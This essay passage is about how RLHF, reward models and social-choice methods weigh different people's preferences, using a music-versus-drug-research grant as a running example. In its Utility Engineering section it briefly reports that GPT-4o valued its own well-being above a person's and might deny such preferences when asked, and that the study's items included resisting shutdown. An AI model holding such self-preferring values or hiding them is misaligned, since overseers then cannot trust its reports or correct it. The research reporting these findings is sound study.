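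If 90 out of 100 volunteers said they were glad to have taken part, their reports could help Dev estimate his own chances of being glad. But the reports wouldn't settle whether he should want to become a person who is glad about it, just as the vampires' enthusiasm doesn't settle whether a human should become a vampire. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Dev can answer this question with his present preferences, and the council could count his answer.

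Music changes people too. Someone who first hears a difficult symphony as noise may love it after ten years of concerts, and few people would say the council should ignore that love because the concerts produced it. Music does usually work more slowly. A concertgoer can decide whether to continue after each concert, with values that have hardly changed since the last one, whereas a drug trial volunteer may change a great deal in an afternoon. But Clara's strict piano teacher shaped her taste before she was old enough to agree to it, while Dev would be an adult who had signed a consent form. If gradual change is better because it leaves people in control, then some musical educations are worse in that respect than a careful drug trial.

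Knowing why people want what they want would help. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a utility function treats preferences as a black box, so it can't show how they should develop when circumstances change. His example is American landowners, who traditionally owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. After people invented aeroplanes, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took little from the landowners and made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited height could not have reached that judgement. Similarly, if Dev wants the research because he hopes to be less afraid of death, he can consider whether he would accept a change in his other values to achieve that.

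### Mill's competent judges

The council might prefer to ask people who have had both experiences. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Bentham had ranked pleasures by their amount, but Mill thought they also differed in quality. He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both give a decided preference" to it. If these people disagreed, the majority would decide.

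Mill wanted the judges to set aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer one of the pleasures. His test would therefore exclude a moral objection like Clara's before anyone added up the scores.

The first difficulty is finding judges who know both. Suppose the city has 10,000 residents, of whom 600 know orchestral music well and 300 have taken the drugs. If knowing one doesn't make people more likely to know the other, only 18 residents know both. Those 18 also chose to try both, so they may be more adventurous than most people. If 12 of them preferred the drugs, that would be weak evidence about what Clara would prefer if she tried the drugs.

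A large study could give both music and the drug to volunteers who know neither, but each experience may change how they judge the other. Someone who has taken the drug may hear music differently, and someone with years of musical training may have learned to distrust any pleasure that comes without effort. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning half the volunteers to music first and half to the drug first. Suppose 70% of the first group end up preferring music and 70% of the second group prefer the drug. The study would then show that the order affects volunteers' preferences, but it wouldn't show which group judges better.

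Mill faced a similar problem with people who knew the higher pleasures and abandoned them for lower ones. He answered that they had lost the capacity for the higher kind, which he compared to a tender plant that dies easily. That may be true of some of them, but someone who loves the drugs could likewise claim that concertgoers who tried them and were unimpressed had minds that were already closed. To use the test, the council would have to know whether a change improves or damages a judge, and it could hardly know that without some view about which pleasure is better.

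Judges can also deceive themselves about their own tastes, as Harsanyi thought some admirers of abstract art might. He called such preferences spurious and would not count them. People may similarly convince themselves that a drug gave them profound insights.

Mill's test compares two pleasures, but a preference for a policy can depend on much more than pleasure, so even an ideal panel wouldn't fully answer the council's question. If everyone who knew both music and drug research found music more pleasant, Dev might still want the research because it could lead to treatments.

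### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain, although most people assume that they want things because they expect to like them. He and his colleagues measured liking in rats by watching the rats' faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains stopped seeking food, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, researchers increased the effect of dopamine, and rats worked harder for sugar without showing more signs of liking it.

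Sotala describes a case in which wanting comes before enjoyment. Rats normally dislike and avoid intensely salty food. When they become short of salt, they start to want it before they have tasted it in that state and learned that they now enjoy it.

This matters for the grant because the lotteries behind the table measure what people choose, and wanting influences choice directly. Some drugs, such as cocaine, strongly affect the dopamine system and can make users want them more and more while enjoying them less. If the research involved such a drug, the preferences of people who had taken it would be poor evidence of how much they enjoyed it. Not all mind-altering drugs do this, so the council would need to know which ones the scientists planned to study. Dev has not taken the drugs, so this evidence doesn't show that his present wish for the research is a craving.

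Sotala suggests that an AI trying to learn human values should focus mainly on what people like, because wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also cites a task in which children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats, and so get only two, even though they understand the rule. An AI that took these choices at face value would conclude that the children preferred fewer treats.

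But liking leaves out much of what people care about, including things they will never experience. Harsanyi argued that people want real success and real love, and would not be content with an illusion that felt the same. He also noted that pleasure often depends on an earlier desire. Fans enjoy their team's victory because they wanted the team to win, so measuring only their enjoyment would leave out the desire that led to it.

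Harsanyi judged an addict's preference by what the person concludes after careful thought, rather than by craving or enjoyment. If an addict decides that he would be better off without the drug and seeks medical help, that is his real preference, even if he gives in the next time he craves it. If he considers the same facts and decides to continue, the council should accept that too. Harsanyi mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. Freud would not have enjoyed or craved the pain, but few people would say that his doctors should have overruled him.

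A considered judgement seems the best guide when someone can give one, but it is less useful for people whose illness affects their judgement. A comment on *Very different very adequate outcomes* describes forms of depression in which a person is miserable but unwilling to change. An AI that accepted whatever such a person agreed to would leave them miserable.

The council could try to count both preferences and enjoyment, but it would need to decide how to weigh one against the other for each person. Suppose Dev prefers drug research to music by 9 points but would enjoy music more, by 3 points on a scale of enjoyment. If each point of enjoyment counts as k points of preference, his combined score favours drug research by 9 − 3k points. When k is above 3, his score favours music, and he and Clara no longer disagree. Another comment suggests setting the weight by asking people to compare the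 intensity of their preferences with that of their enjoyments. If Dev answers by saying how much enjoyment he would give up to get what he wants, he is stating another preference, so the weight given to his enjoyment would itself depend on his preferences.

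## How do AI systems weigh one person's preferences against another's?

When developers train a chatbot on feedback from people who disagree, they combine those people's preferences, usually without deciding how much each person's should count. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher, without letting it change too much from how it wrote before.

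Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that someone picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the rewards matters. With no gap, people pick A half the time. With a gap of 1 they pick it 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

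### When steady choices count as strong desires

Suppose 100 residents compare an answer that recommends funding music (M) with one that recommends funding drug research (D). The sixty who favour M choose it only 60% of the time, while the forty who favour D choose it 99% of the time. M then wins 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 1% = 36.4% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives D the higher reward. If the sixty also chose their favourite 99% of the time, M would win 59.8% of the comparisons and get the higher reward.

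Nobody changed sides between the two cases. The forty prevail in the first because the sixty choose less consistently, and the formula treats inconsistent choices as a sign of a small gap. To see what this assumes, we can give each person utilities of their own and write the chance that they pick A as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where β sets how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. If β is 1 for everyone, choosing M 60% of the time means a gap of 0.41, and choosing D 99% of the time means a gap of 4.6. Each of the forty then counts as wanting D about eleven times as strongly as each of the sixty wants M.

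But people can also waver for other reasons, such as being tired or reading too fast to notice the difference between the answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes β as a "rationality parameter", ranging from zero for completely random choice to infinity for perfect choice. If the sixty were in a hurry and their β was a tenth of the forty's, their utility gap would be about 4.1. Their total would be 243 against the forty's 184, and M would win. Asking each person a thousand more questions wouldn't separate β from the utility gap, because the formula contains only their product. A developer who assumes the same β for everyone therefore fixes the relative weight of their preferences, much as someone does by counting everyone's just-noticeable differences equally.

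Developers also tend to pool the choices without recording who made them. If 36 residents wanted M, 64 wanted D and each chose their favourite 99% of the time, M would win 36.3% of the comparisons. That is almost the same as in the first case, although most residents now favour D.

### The voting rule behind the rewards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns from people's pooled choices. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects those choices but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who is choosing. The paper proves that the learned rewards rank answers exactly as a Borda count does, by how often each answer beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any reward.

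Suppose half the people giving feedback have Clara's preferences, half have Dev's, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer from the two shown. The rewards then rank the answers as the Borda count ranked the council's options. Music comes first only if the developers sometimes show an answer recommending no grant, so their choice of which answers to show can decide the result. People also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone like Dev claimed to prefer no grant to music, all four answers would tie.

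Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

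An invented example shows when the consistency of people's choices would reveal the difference in stakes. Suppose 80 of 100 students would gain 1 unit each from other content, and 20 low-income students would gain 100 units each from reading about the grant, for totals of 80 and 2,000. If everyone always picks their favourite, other content wins 80% of the comparisons, regardless of the size of the gains. If the 80 care so little that they pick other content only 55% of the time, while the 20 pick the grant 99% of the time, the grant wins 55.8%. How well the low-income students do therefore depends on how inconsistently the majority answers.

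As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree. They also show that if people reported utilities instead of making choices, ordinary regression would learn the average utility. But Clara's 10 and Dev's 10 would then count equally, so someone would still have to justify putting them on the same scale.

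### How far short of the best average?

Suppose we accept a common β and want the language model to maximize people's average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a training method can fail at this. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, people could get only half the average utility that was possible.

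They assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, that everyone has the same β, and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

however many people take part.

| β | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Highest possible distortion of RLHF |
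|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column covers the case where the language model may change as much as training requires. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, roughly twice that of the best method.

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because almost everyone with a clear preference then chooses their favourite nearly every time, and their choices no longer show how much they care. The 100 residents also illustrate this. If the sixty choose M 85% of the time, M wins 51.4% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. But on the common scale, the sixty's utility gaps add up to 104 and the forty's to 184, so drug research has the higher total.

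The proof that no method can do better uses a population whose pooled choices split about evenly between any two answers. Suppose β is 5 and there are 1,000 users and several hundred possible answers. One special answer has a value of 1 for 199 of the users and 0 for the other 801. Each of the remaining answers has a value of 0 for the 199 and 0.1 for the 801. The 199 nearly always choose the special answer, and the 801 choose against it 62% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even, because every user values those answers equally. The special answer is worth 0.199 on average and the others about 0.08, but the pooled choices don't show which answer is special.

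If each person made many comparisons and the developers kept track of them, they could in principle find the 199. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF still can't guarantee less distortion, because it wouldn't use this information.

RLHF can do far worse when the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour. The proof of this can be adapted to a case with 10,000 users, three answers and a β of 10. Three users value answer B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. The remaining 9,997 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Suppose the developers almost always ask users to compare C with either A or B. B wins 0.035% of its comparisons and A only 0.027%, because three users strongly prefer B, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never writes C, and the requirement to stay close to its original behaviour prevents it from learning to, training will push it towards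 B. The average utility of B is 0.0003, while that of A is about 0.1, more than 300 times as much.

An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this failure. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. Its worst-case distortion is the lowest that any method can guarantee, even when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour.

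These are constructed worst cases, and they don't show that any deployed chatbot falls this far short. The shortfall is also measured on a scale set by the common β. If the 199 users were simply more careful readers than the rest, the answer treated as best might not be the best one.

One way to do better is to give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a chatbot that knows which groups its users belong to. If half the users want one answer, half want another and nobody values both, any single policy gives users an average value of 0.5. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give everyone 1. Overlapping groups are harder, because someone who belongs to several still gets only one answer. The paper's method matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once. The researchers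 tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

When an AI's answer affects only the person who asked, personalising it removes much of the need to weigh people's preferences against each other. Clara's chatbot can talk about Mozart while Dev's talks about drug trials. But a city has one budget for everyone, so it can't personalise the choice between funding the orchestra Clara wants and the laboratory Dev wants.

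### Putting the weights in the open

For decisions that affect several people, developers could learn each person's preferences separately and then choose how much weight to give each person. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. They describe an AI by its "impact", the average difference between its decisions and random choices, which makes each person's gain or loss a simple sum.

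Suppose an AI regularly decides between music and drug research, and about tram lines. Let g be how far its chance of choosing music is above one half, and t how far its chance of building the tram is above one half. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5. Compared with random choice, Clara gains 10g and Dev gains 12t − 9g. With a relative weight of w, the total is

(10 − 9w)g + 12wt.

The possible impacts form a square, and the highest total is always at a corner. The AI should always build the tram. It should always fund music if the weight w is below 10/9 and always fund drug research if w is above 10/9. A tiny change in w can therefore change every grant the AI awards.

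Wojtowicz and colleagues require someone to supply the weights, and cite Harsanyi's theorem to support a weighted sum. This makes the weights more explicit than in RLHF, where they depend on how consistently people choose. But the individual utilities still come from the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β for everyone. Setting every w to 1 therefore weighs people's desires equally only if equally consistent choices reflect equally strong desires.

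Their framework can also limit how much anyone loses. Suppose w is 1, the grant is the only decision, and nobody may end up more than 1.5 units below what random choice would give them. Dev loses 9g, so g can be at most 1/6, and the AI funds music two times in three instead of every time. This protects Dev, but the limit also depends on the scale of his utilities. If someone doubled them all and halved w to match, the total would stay the same, but the limit would reduce music's chance to 58%.

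The paper also considers how to stop people from lying about their preferences. One method is to have people vote for or against each decision, ignoring how strongly they feel. Another is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences. Both remove the incentive to exaggerate, but only by discarding the information about strength that the weighted sum is calculated from.

### When the model does the comparing

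A language model can also compare people directly, without being given a formula. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what weights such models use. They gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and the model had to reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

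They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. These utilities fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

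To compare people, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N lives) = a × ln(N) + b.

They could then calculate how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although it might deny such preferences if asked directly.

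The form of the curve can make a modest difference look large. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(difference in b ÷ a). With a difference of 2.3, the rate is about 10 to 1 if a is 1, but 100 to 1 if a is 0.5. A model whose choices change little with the numbers involved has a low a, so it may seem to value some people far more than others when it is mostly insensitive to quantity.

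Other researchers have questioned whether forced choices reveal the model's values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked some countries' lives above others'. When the scale included a neutral midpoint, the model consistently valued all lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends". Some of these neutral answers may be reasonable, as they would be for someone who accepts only partial comparability.

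A defender of forced choice can reply that people who say they value everyone equally may still discriminate when they have to choose. An AI that dispatches ambulances, for example, has to choose where to send them and can't answer "neutral". This is a good reason to test forced choices, but the test should resemble the choice the AI will face, and the original question may not. It asks which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option will die. When someone reran the experiment with this stated, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. A member of the original team answered that they had meant to compare pieces of news, and that letting the model reason first also brought the rates much closer to equality.

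So even a precise exchange rate may not be a relative weight in this report's sense. If a model prefers to hear that a patient in Nigeria has survived, it might value Nigerian lives more, or it might take the news as a hopeful sign about Nigerian hospitals. Clara's objection to drug research raised a similar question about what a preference is a preference for.

Newer models also give coherent answers to forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven of these models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. But as the paper's title indicates, such preferences don't reliably carry over into what the models do. An AI adviser might rank residents' interests one way when asked and another way when it drafts the city's budget.

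Language models could instead estimate what Clara and Dev want and leave the weighing to someone else. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a model's estimates of a person's preferences fit a single utility function measured in dollars. The choices concerned flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms. The estimates didn't fit such a function, so some of them must be wrong if the person's own preferences do fit one. Even estimates that passed the test could be inaccurate, according to the paper. Dollars would also be a poor unit for comparing Clara's preferences with Dev's, because she earns ten times as much as he does.

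### Stable weights and justified weights

Even if researchers solved all these problems and found a model that weighed people's preferences the same way however the question was worded, they would know how the model compares people but still not know whether it should compare them that way.

A program could count each of Dev's units twice because his name comes later in the alphabet than Clara's, and still rank every option without a cycle, satisfy expected utility theory and give the same answer in seven languages. It would pass every test of coherence that a program with a weight of 1 would pass, because any positive weights are consistent with the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. A biased weight can therefore be as stable as a well-judged one, but stability still matters because a council can't examine or correct a weight that changes with the wording of a question.

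Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly. They tested this with language models playing the citizens, and report that it reduced political bias in one model and that the effect carried over to new questions. A real assembly could give residents a reason to accept how the model weighs people's preferences, in line with Gabriel's view that fair principles can come from public discussion and voting. The language models in the experiment may predict fairly well what residents would say, but residents have not authorised them to speak on their behalf.

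### Should an AI add up preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the starting point of much of this research, which they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. This approach tries to make AI systems satisfy a person's preferences, or the combined preferences of several people. They argue that we can't use expected utility theory to judge which preferences are acceptable, and that combined preferences may not reflect what is valuable, good for people or morally acceptable.

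This objection is especially strong for comparisons between people. The theory requires a council to be coherent, and the council can be coherent with a weight of 0.5 or 2. If Dev asks why his units count for half as much as Clara's, the council can't justify the weight by saying that it has never contradicted itself. It needs a reason, such as a moral principle or an agreement that both of them accept, and utility theory doesn't provide one.

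Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers confuse people's judgements about a particular standard with what they prefer overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some people were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Someone who marks a refusal as less harmful may not want the AI to refuse. Adding up these choices to measure how well off people would be treats their judgements about a standard as personal desires.

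They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles rather than combined preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Many systems would follow different standards, instead of one system serving the preferences of all humanity. For the grant, Clara and Dev might agree that an AI adviser should apply published criteria, disclose who paid for it and treat similar applications alike. They could accept these rules without agreeing on how strongly either of them feels.

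Those standards would rule out many bad decisions, but the adviser probably couldn't use them to choose between two good applications. If the criteria include "benefit to residents", the adviser has to judge whether a concert season benefits Clara more than a drug trial benefits Dev. If it should give priority to people who are worse off, it has to compare how well off Clara and Dev are.

A defender of aggregation can argue that an AI making thousands of decisions will favour some people's interests over others', whether or not anyone writes down a weight. Writing the weights down lets residents check them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can add limits on harm, so a weighted sum doesn't have to sacrifice a minority. Negotiation, meanwhile, tends to favour people who are organised, patient or comfortable without an agreement, and someone who needs an ambulance can't wait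 for the talks to finish.

The defender can also appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, but that is less persuasive here because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject one of its assumptions, that rational decision-makers must satisfy expected utility theory. They are willing to leave some options unranked. That is reasonable for values, but a city with one grant must still choose what to do, and doing nothing is the option Dev likes least.

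The two sides may be closer than they seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For example, hospitals and patients' groups could agree on a points system for allocating kidneys, and an AI could then apply it consistently by adding up the points. The agreement would justify the weights. Neither side can justify a weight that comes only from how steadily people clicked on one answer rather than another.
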